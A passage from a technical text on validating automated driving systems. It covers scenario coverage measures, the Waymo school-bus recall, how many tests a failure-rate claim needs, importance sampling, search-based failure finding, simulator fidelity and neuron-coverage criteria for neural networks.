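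SCOUT scored 0.80 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false and missed labels, compared with 0.84 for the large model. These scores measure agreement with the automated tool's labels, not how many conflict types the fleet has encountered. For turning conflicts, about one in five of SCOUT's positive labels was wrong, and it missed 28% of the true cases. Labels this accurate are good enough to estimate how common a frequent type is. But if a team marks a rare type as covered the first time it appears, a single wrong label can hide a gap, so a person should check the scenes labeled as each rare type.

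Neither measure accounts for how often a situation will occur in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a test result means little without this information. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

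Wiesbrock's method divides the operational design domain into classes of situations and gives each a probability. Engineers specify how common each attribute is and how attributes affect one another (pedestrians are rarer in rain, for example), and algorithms calculate the probabilities of the combinations. The team should keep dividing a class until the component is equally likely to fail anywhere within it, although Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically. Testers then use the probabilities to draw test cases or reweight existing results. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation and reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough probabilities gave better results than combinatorial selection.

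Reweighting the cut-in tests to match real traffic can change whether the car meets the requirement. If a test set contains the 64 combinations of speed difference, gap and sun direction equally often, the car fails 1 test in 64, far more than the permitted 1 in 1,000. But if each of the three critical values occurs in 5% of real cut-ins, independently of the others, the failing combination occurs in 1 cut-in out of 8,000, and the car meets the requirement.

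Wiesbrock's objection to combinatorial testing is therefore right for estimating a failure rate, but combinatorial testing is better for finding failures. A random sample of 1,000 realistic cut-ins would have about a 12% chance of including the failing combination, while a set that covers all triples is certain to include it. A team needs both kinds of test and should report them separately.

An acceptable average risk can also hide a much higher risk for one group of people. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that misses people with light skin in 1 case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in 1 case in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 1 in 100 million. That could satisfy a limit on the average, so the limit has to apply to each group.

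| Measure | What it counts | When an item counts as covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise testing | pairs of listed values | both values occur in the same test |
| Graph patterns (Mühlenstädt and Bause) | arrangements of road users | a scene contains the pattern |
| SCOUT (Yildiz and colleagues) | types of conflict | the network detects the type in a recording |
| Probabilistic ODD (Wiesbrock) | classes of situations, weighted by frequency | the tests include the class in proportion to its probability |

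Any of these measures can count an item as covered even if the car crashed during the test, so a coverage figure should be reported with the pass rate.

### Factors that nobody listed

All these measures depend on a description that somebody wrote. If the description omits a factor, the lack of tests for it doesn't lower the coverage figure, which can still reach 100%.

Suppose the eight-factor cut-in set has reached full pairwise coverage when an engineer realises that the other vehicle may carry a load that sticks out at the back. The engineer adds a ninth factor with four values (no load, a ladder, timber and pipes), which raises the number of value pairs from 448 to 576. All the existing tests used vehicles without a load, so they cover only 32 of the 128 new pairs. Coverage drops from 100% to 83%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

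A finer description helps only with the factors it contains. Wiesbrock's probabilities, for instance, are valid only if the list of classes covers the ODD. In Mühlenstädt and Bause's study, 38% of road users matched no pattern, which is at least a sign that the list of patterns is incomplete. But matching can reveal gaps only in properties that the graph records, such as position and speed, and the graph does not record an overhanging ladder.

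### A recall over stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Drivers there must remain stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then set off too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes this to a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, combined with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on.

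NHTSA notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. All of those miles came before the August release, so they could not have revealed a fault that the release introduced. They also do not show which tests Waymo ran before deploying the release.

Waymo's software already had features for school buses, but the fault arose from the combination of a stopped school bus, the feature for priority vehicles and the new prediction method. The last two are parts of the software, so even a perfect description of roads, traffic and weather would not include them. Coverage achieved with one release therefore does not carry over to the next.

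Common ways of describing scenarios would not have made the school bus stand out much either. The graph patterns represent it as just another vehicle. SCOUT's conflict types describe collisions and near-collisions, so they may not include a car that passes a stopped bus without endangering anyone. Shinde and colleagues list 21 driving behaviours, including responding to stop signs and emergency vehicles but not to school buses, though they say the list is incomplete.

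Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it tested its software on school buses in Austin, Texas. Violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by January.

One of these incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A scenario set that describes only the road and the vehicles on it would also have omitted the possibility of a wrong answer from the remote assistant.

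In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. None of the incidents in the recall report led to a collision.

### Looking for what the description leaves out

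Developers usually handle unlisted factors by continuing to collect data after deployment and adding whatever they find, but the system can stay in use while they prepare a fix. Waymo found the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September 2025, and the corrected software began to reach the cars 44 days later. At about two million miles a week, the fleet drove more than 12 million miles in that time, while children were getting on and off buses.

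Monitoring also depends on someone recognising an event as a failure. If a car's software wrongly determines that the car may proceed, nothing prompts it to flag that decision. In Austin, the school district kept its own record of violations, and its buses carried cameras aimed at passing traffic. Developers should therefore seek reports from people outside the company as well as search their own logs.

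A team can also estimate how much remains unseen. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, does this by counting the types of situation observed exactly once. If a team sorts 10,000 recorded encounters into types and 40 of these types occur only once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. A car with 50 encounters a day would encounter a new type every five days on average. The estimate can help a team decide whether to keep recording, without anyone having to guess what the new types will be.

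The estimate of unseen types assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, which is no longer true when the fleet moves to another city. It also doesn't measure whether a new type is harmless or deadly. Most importantly, it depends on how the team sorts the recordings. If the labels include "stopped bus" but not the position of the stop arm, every stopped school bus falls into a familiar type, and the estimate stays low.

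A team that learns of an event like the one in Austin can turn it into a logical scenario. The ranges might include a bus on either side of the road, a stop arm that stays out for 10 to 90 seconds, up to five other vehicles driving past, and a correct, wrong or missing answer from remote assistance. The car passes if it stays stopped until the bus has retracted the arm and turned off its red lights. The team should run this scenario on every later release, including those with no changes related to school buses.

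## Deciding how many tests to run and searching for rare failures

As the cut-in tests showed, estimating a failure rate and finding failures require different kinds of test. To estimate the rate, the team must decide how many scenarios it needs to draw at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. To find failures, it concentrates on difficult scenarios and must decide where to look.

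### How many passes are enough

Suppose the car fails in a fraction p of encounters, and the team tests it in n encounters drawn at random. If the encounters are independent, the car passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a car that fails too often to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost −p. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the team needs 29,956 passes and no failures. The city car's limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 passes.

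The test gets longer if the team wants to allow for some failures:

| Failures allowed | Encounters for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Encounters for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,400 if it sees one failure. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the team would accept it 7.6% of the time.

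A car that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A team that expects to beat the limit by a small margin should therefore plan a longer test that allows several failures.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so if engineers fix a fault during the test, the count starts again. When developers retrain a network every month, restarting the count can be a harder constraint than the number of tests.

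*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" means a car over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a car that passed has a 95% probability of being under the limit. Suppose that of ten releases, one practically never fails and the other nine each fail in exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters. The good release passes, and each of the others has a 5% chance of passing, so on average 0.45 of them pass too. A release that passes therefore has only a 69% probability of being the good one.

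Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test, and developers rarely have a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and uses the least favourable prior that fits it. If the developers were already confident, this can make the required testing much shorter, but they have to justify that confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of the method. One uses a small fleet's safe operation to justify a larger fleet. Another reuses some evidence from before a software change, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the August 2025 release that led to Waymo's school bus recall.

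### Why an hour of video is not 108,000 tests

A detector's results on consecutive camera images are not independent, because at 30 images a second a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 46 centimetres between images. The formula assumes independent results. If the detector handled all 108,000 images from an hour of driving correctly, the formula therefore could not be used to conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 image in 36,000.

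In the earlier example of persistent misses, with ten images a second, the probability of a miss was 80% after another miss and 1.5% after a detection. The difference, 0.785, is the correlation r between consecutive images. For a sequence like this, a standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent images by dividing the number of images by (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 8.3 here. The 36,000 images in an hour therefore give as much information about the miss rate as about 4,340 independent ones. Tripling the frame rate to 30 images a second adds almost no information, because the correlation rises to 0.92 and the divisor to 24.8, making the hour's 108,000 images equivalent to about 4,350 independent ones.

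Even 4,350 is too high because the formula accounts only for correlation between images close together in time. All the images from that hour also share the same weather, town and camera. If 12 pedestrians crossed the road, the team has tested the detector on only 12 people. At that rate, recording the 3,000 encounters needed for the city car's requirement would take 250 hours, preferably spread over many places and seasons.

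*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes correlation between runs in the reliability calculation. Its model has two unknowns, the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous run did.

Running one concrete scenario 30,000 times in simulation tests only that scenario, and 30,000 slight variations on 50 recorded scenes mostly test those 50 scenes. The formula doesn't apply to a pairwise test set, because the team chose its scenarios for variety instead of drawing them at random.

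### What miles on the road can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles driven. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A fleet that really is 20% better than human drivers would need 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release.

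Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the 275 million in that calculation. But the calculation assumes no deaths. Its benchmark also covers every kind of US road, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately.

The mileage is large enough to draw conclusions about more common crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo would expect human drivers to have 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. The human rate includes a correction for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

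The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicate reports and keeping only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator, but it compares the proportions of different crash types, which don't measure how often the cars crash.

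These figures are good evidence about the service as a whole over several years, but weak evidence about the current software, because Waymo pools data from all its releases. They also count only crashes, so they leave out the school bus incidents in the recall report. A low crash rate cannot verify a particular network, because the rate also depends on the other sensors, the planning software and the remote assistants.

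Driver assistance systems have more attainable targets. In an example in ISO 21448, an emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people caused one every million kilometres (an illustrative figure), the developers would need to drive three million kilometres without a false braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that this calculation assumes a constant rate and independent events. A metal bridge that triggers the brakes every time a test car passes under it would violate both assumptions. They also reviewed ways to shorten such road tests and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

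### Estimating a one-in-a-million probability

Some failures are so rare that a team cannot estimate their probability just by counting them, even in a simulator. A team that sees k failures in n random runs estimates the failure probability p as k/n. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p when p is small. A relative standard error of 10% requires np = 100, or about 100 observed failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. A hundred simulators running 20-second scenarios in real time would need 231 days.

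Importance sampling reduces this number by running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards:

1. Specify how common each scenario x is in real traffic, r(x).
2. Choose a different distribution for the tests, q(x), that makes dangerous scenarios more common. This is the proposal.
3. Draw n scenarios from q and run them.
4. Give each scenario the weight r(x)/q(x). A scenario that the tests use ten times too often has a weight of 0.1.
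5. Add up the weights of the scenarios in which the car failed, and divide by n.

As a formula, with f(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [r(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

On average this gives the right answer, because the q in the weight cancels the q the team used to draw the scenario. This works only if q is above zero for every scenario in which the car can fail.

The cut-in failure from the previous section occurs only when speed difference, gap and sun direction all take critical values. Each critical value is present in 5% of real cut-ins, and the failure has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Plain sampling would need about 800,000 runs to estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

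Suppose the team raises each of the three values to 50% in its tests. One run in eight now fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.05/0.5)³, or 0.001. An eighth of 0.001 is 1 in 8,000, the correct failure rate, and the team needs only 700 runs to get the same 10% error.

### How a poor proposal misleads

Now suppose the car has another fault that nobody knows about. It causes a failure in 1 out of 2,000 real cut-ins, and only when none of the three critical values is present. This failure is four times as common as the known one, so the true total failure rate is 1 in 1,600.

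The proposal makes such cut-ins rarer, since each factor now takes a non-critical value 50% of the time instead of 95%. The unknown failure occurs in only about 1 test in 13,700. The team has a 95% chance of completing its 700 runs without seeing it. It would then report a probability of 1 in 8,000, with a standard error of about 10%, when the true value is five times as high. The team could not detect this from its results, because it calculates the standard error from the same runs that missed the failure.

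If the unknown failure appears, it has a weight of 6.9, compared with 0.001 for the others. That one run raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, far above the true value. A very large weight is therefore a sign that the proposal samples some failures too rarely. The team can draw a fifth of its scenarios according to real traffic frequencies, which keeps every weight at or below 5. This limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but 700 runs would still probably miss it.

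Engineers often let an algorithm choose the proposal. The cross-entropy method starts with a guess, runs some scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. It can narrow in on the first dangerous area it finds. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) compares several methods and reports that cross-entropy with a simple proposal settled on one dangerous area, while two more flexible methods found several. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) recommends combining several proposals so that each dangerous area has its own, which still requires finding all the areas.

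Realistic traffic adds another difficulty, because the other road users make hundreds of decisions in a single drive. If the team changes the probability of each one, the weight is a product of hundreds of ratios and can become extremely large or small. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses this problem. In its simulation, the surrounding vehicles drive normally except at critical moments, when a trained network makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely, and the weights correct for the change. The researchers trained the network only on the moments in the driving data that could affect safety. They tested the method with a real automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that it was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

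That speed-up reduces the number of tests needed but doesn't make r(x), the description of real traffic, any more accurate. In the cut-in example, if low sun ahead occurs in 10% of real cut-ins instead of the 5% in r(x), the true failure probability is twice the estimate, however many runs the team adds.

### Searching for failures

To find failures, the team needs an objective function, a score that shows how close a run came to failure. It doesn't need weights. For a cut-in, the smallest distance between the two vehicles is a better score than "crash or no crash", which has the same value for nearly every run and so gives the search no direction.

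A search-based test starts with a few scenarios, changes them slightly, runs the new versions, keeps those with the most dangerous scores and repeats. With the city car, it might go like this:

| Step | Change | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start: 20 km/h slower, 15 m gap, sun behind | 6.3 m |
| 2 | gap 12 m | 3.3 m |
| 3 | speed difference 15 km/h | 5.9 m, so discard the change |
| 4 | gap 10 m | 1.3 m |
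| 5 | sun low ahead | collision |

Five runs are enough here because each step toward the failure also reduces the distance. The score would not guide the search toward the school bus failure, because a car can pass a stopped bus illegally without coming close to anyone. That search would need a different score, such as how far the car moves while the stop arm is out.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Its developers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and later applied it to cars. At each step of the simulation, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's pace. The algorithm's reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances reduce the reward more. If a run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came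 close to failing.

For example, suppose one path to a crash requires a pedestrian to hesitate and then step out, and each action has a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.6. Another path requires two events with a probability of 0.01 each, and their logarithms add up to −9.2. The algorithm ranks the first path higher, and engineers should probably fix that one first.

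In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso and colleagues observed that adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely crash, tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid and to return to the same kind of failure. They changed the reward to favour crashes in which the car behaved improperly and crashes that differ from those already found.

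For the city car, a simple calculation can classify many of these cases. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, braking takes 2.2 metres even with no delay, so a cut-in at 2 metres ends in a collision whatever the software does. Between 2.2 and 8.7 metres, a system that reacts faster could avoid the crash, but the car's time budget does not require it to. Above 8.7 metres, a crash means the car violated a requirement. For more complicated scenarios, a team can compare the car with a model of an attentive driver in the same situation. Waymo does this in its research, modelling a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the conflict.

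Searches also find failures that are possible only because of mistakes in the simulation. If the limits on sideways speed are too loose, the easiest way to cause a crash is to make another car jump into the lane. The team has to enforce physical limits during the search to avoid spending its time sorting out impossible scenarios.

### SafePlanner

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for failures in the planner of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system. The planner decides where the car goes and is largely structured code rather than a single neural network. It sorts each situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign.

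The team extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code. They could test only 30, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked the information needed for the others. They combined those 30 with behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in while slowing down, to produce 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Its score combined the average distance to that vehicle with how far the car deviated from its lane's centre and direction. A run failed if the car hit something, stopped for too long, or did not complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

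SafePlanner found 520 failures in 20,635 tests. Kim and colleagues sorted these by hand into 156 groups and then 15 underlying faults, 14 of them previously unknown. They repaired four of the faults, and the failures caused by those four disappeared without apparent side effects.

In at least 407 of the 520 failures, the car stopped for too long or failed to complete a manoeuvre, and at most 113 were collisions. In one fault, the car failed to change lanes near a stop sign and calculated a new route after its front had crossed the stop line. The planner no longer recognised the stop sign scene, but only that scene could remove the virtual wall that had made the car stop, so the car stayed there permanently. As in the Waymo school bus case, this failure came from an interaction between features that each had a sensible purpose.

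The 520 failures are 2.5% of the tests, but this is not a failure rate for Apollo because the search favoured dangerous scenarios and did not weight the results by how often those scenarios occur.

An evaluation of SafePlanner tested whether its search helped by running it and three simpler versions for nine hours each. SafePlanner found ten distinct faults. Random testing found four, all within the first three hours. The version without structured scenarios and the version without guided search each found seven. The advantage over random testing is large, but with one reported result for each version, chance could explain part of the difference between ten and seven.

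The score averages distance over a 30-second run, so a near miss that lasts half a second barely changes it. The smallest distance would show the near miss clearly. The search did not include pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so it could not find failures that involve them.

### Whether a simulated failure would happen on the road

A crash found by SafePlanner shows why engineers have to examine each simulated failure before they act on it. The car hit a stopped vehicle that its perception software had not detected reliably until it was about 20 metres away. Full braking should still have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres. Kim and colleagues traced the crash to a part of the planner that favoured a comfortable ride over hard braking, a fault that would also matter on a real road. The late detection is harder to interpret. Apollo's networks may be poor at long range, or they may have performed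 badly on the simulator's artificial sensor data.

In the other, the car did not change lanes, and so did not reach its destination, because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart in the simulator's map and the software allowed at most 3.80. The map gave a lane width of 3.5 metres, which does not match that spacing. Real maps contain errors too, so the fault was worth fixing, but the simulation cannot show how often it would occur.

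Sensor realism matters most when the component under test is a network that processes images. A simulated camera may leave out glare, dirt on the lens or motion blur. The network can fail a simulated test because of an artificial texture that never occurs on real roads. It can also pass because simulated pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones. A false pass is more dangerous than a false failure because testers are less likely to investigate it.

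Simulators may also give different results when they run the same scenario twice, for instance because the computer handles parallel tasks in a different order. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Amini, Naseri and Nejati tested two widely used simulators in five setups and found that inconsistent results were common and could substantially affect randomized searches. Such a search keeps the runs with the most dangerous scores, so it tends to keep runs that were dangerous by chance. The team should repeat each reported failure and state how often it recurred. They should also repeat passes close to the limit. If a scenario fails in one run out of ten, it takes 29 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

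A second simulator provides another check. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of search on a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators. They found several of the same weaknesses in both, but identical scenarios led to different safety violations, and cars and pedestrians moved differently.

The most direct way to check simulated results is to repeat the tests with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated a car running Apollo, then reproduced a selection of safe and unsafe cases on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the unsafe cases were unsafe again, and 93.3% of the safe cases were safe again. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests, although more than a third of its failures did not recur. Both percentages are uncertain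 because there were few track tests.

An error rate like this is acceptable in a search, because a false alarm only takes time to check. It is a much bigger problem when estimating a failure rate. Suppose the city car passes 30,000 random simulated encounters, but 1 in 1,000 of those passes would have been a failure on the road. The real failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the team cannot discover this by running more simulations. The team would need about 30,000 physical tests, as many as the simulation was supposed to replace, to show from pass and fail results alone that the simulator wrongly passes fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000.

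Comparing measurements takes fewer tests than comparing outcomes. A team can run 50 matched encounters on the track and in the simulator, and record the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian in each. If detection on the track comes 3 metres later on average, the team can add that delay to the simulation and run the tests again. This corrects the average difference in the conditions that the 50 encounters cover, but it cannot rule out a rare condition in which the real camera performs far worse than the simulated one.

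## Measuring coverage inside the network

A coverage report helps a team decide when it has tested handwritten code enough, but a single input can run all of a neural network's code. Since 2017, researchers have instead tried measuring which neurons the tests switch on, how strongly, and in what combinations. Most of these measures are easy to compute, but most of the evidence so far suggests that test sets with high coverage by these measures are no better at finding errors.

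### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC = (neurons with an output above t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

Tools often scale the outputs of each layer to between 0 and 1 before applying the threshold. The measurement takes one run of the network per test and one stored bit per neuron, so it needs little more computation and memory than an accuracy test.

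Tests can reach 100% neuron coverage and still miss a violation, as a network with two neurons shows. Let h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), and the output be h1 + h2. With t = 0, the inputs 1 and −1 reach 100% coverage because the first activates h1 and the second activates h2. Suppose the output must not exceed 1. Both tests produce exactly 1 and pass, but the input 3 produces 3 and violates the requirement. Neuron coverage cannot reveal this violation because it counts activations of 1 and 3 equally.

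### Dividing up each neuron's range

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in a set of criteria called DeepGauge. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. K-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections:

KMNC = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × all neurons)

Boundary coverage counts the neurons that the tests push outside the range:

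NBC = (neurons pushed above their highest value + neurons pushed below their lowest) / (2 × all neurons)

Both need an extra run through the training data. K-multisection coverage also stores k bits per neuron, and full coverage takes at least k tests because each test reaches at most one section of each neuron.

If the two-neuron network's training inputs ranged from −2 to 2 and k is 4, the inputs 1 and −1 reach two of each neuron's four sections, for 50% coverage. Reaching the top section of h1 requires an input above 1.5, and such an input exposes the fault. But if the training inputs ranged only from −1 to 1, tests within that range can reach 100% coverage without the output exceeding 1.

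Boundary coverage would expose the fault in that case, because it requires inputs beyond 1 and −1. It can't exceed 50% here, since neither neuron can go below zero. It exposes the fault only because the limit lies at the edge of the training data. If the limit were 2, the inputs 1.5 and −1.5 would reach the highest possible boundary coverage and pass, but the input 3 would still fail.

### A version of MC/DC for neurons

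Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the strict code criterion in which each condition must change a decision by itself. In their sign-sign criterion, a neuron is a condition and a neuron in the next layer is a decision. Two tests cover the pair if the condition neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the decision neuron switches too:

SS = (covered pairs) / (all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers)

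The toy network from the first section has three neurons in each of two hidden layers, which makes nine pairs with one neuron from each layer. Changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) changes the totals in the first hidden layer from 0.4, 0 and −0.1 to −1, 2 and −1. Sun and colleagues count a total of zero as on, so only the first neuron switches. In the next layer, the totals change from 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4 to −14, 12 and 8, so the first and last neurons switch. These two tests cover two of the nine pairs.

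The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of tests. An ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, has 12,500 pairs of neurons, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs of tests. Ordinary inputs rarely switch just one neuron in a layer, so Sun and colleagues generate suitable tests with linear programming or, for large networks, gradient-based search.

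### Measuring surprise

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much a test differs from the training data as the network represents it. The tool records the outputs of all neurons in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, a(x), and compares it with the lists for the training inputs. The likelihood-based version places a bell-shaped function K around each training input's list and averages them:

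f(x) = average of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the training inputs xᵢ

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

The distance-based version divides one distance by another:

DSA(x) = (distance from a(x) to the nearest training input of the predicted class) / (distance from that training input to the nearest one of another class)

For example, suppose the layer has a single neuron. Its value is 5 for the test, 3 for the nearest training input of the predicted class, and 10 for the nearest training input of another class. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) divides the distance from the test to the first training input, 2, by the distance between the two training inputs, 7, which gives a surprise of 0.29. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) instead divides by the distance from the test to the second training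 input, 5, which gives 0.4. A report should state which formula it uses.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values between a lower and an upper limit into n sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. The user has to choose the layer, the limits and n. In the distance-based version, calculating the distances directly for 10,000 tests and 60,000 training images takes 600 million comparisons. This version also needs classes, so it doesn't work for a network that outputs a steering angle.

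### The same tests, many different figures

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied these criteria, except surprise coverage, to standard test sets for three networks: LeNet-1, which reads handwritten digits; ResNet20, which recognises objects in small photographs; and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway's centre line.

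| Coverage (%) | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 24 | 14 | 53 |
| K-multisection, k = 10 | 95 | 99 | 62 |
| K-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60 | 71 | 44 |
| Boundary | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Sign-sign | 6 | 25 | 28 |

Changing only the threshold lowers ResNet20's neuron coverage from 100% to 14%. The network classified only 68.7% of the test images correctly, so the tests that activated every neuron included thousands of images it misclassified. Usman and colleagues applied sign-sign coverage to groups of neurons instead of single ones to keep it manageable on large networks, so their sign-sign figures are not comparable with counts of single-neuron pairs.

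### Early support and its main flaw

Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage measures how comprehensive a test set is. On three networks that read MNIST digits, all 10,000 test images together reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage. Retraining on images from their coverage-guided tool improved accuracy by up to 3%. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that other experiments reached nearly 100% coverage with 25 random inputs, and that testers can still find errors after reaching full coverage.

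Ma and colleagues found that their coverage measures rose when they added adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to make the network err. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. Their comparison was flawed because adding these examples also made the test set larger. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size using ResNet-20 and photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Five thousand ordinary images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

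*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a related explanation based on preliminary experiments. Coverage-guided tools also search for adversarial inputs, and that search probably accounts for the errors they find.

### Tests of the link between coverage and errors

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link by deliberately increasing coverage. They used eight networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road images with steering angles. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards more even activation across neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets, each starting from 100 images, and calculated how strongly neuron coverage correlated with three qualities.

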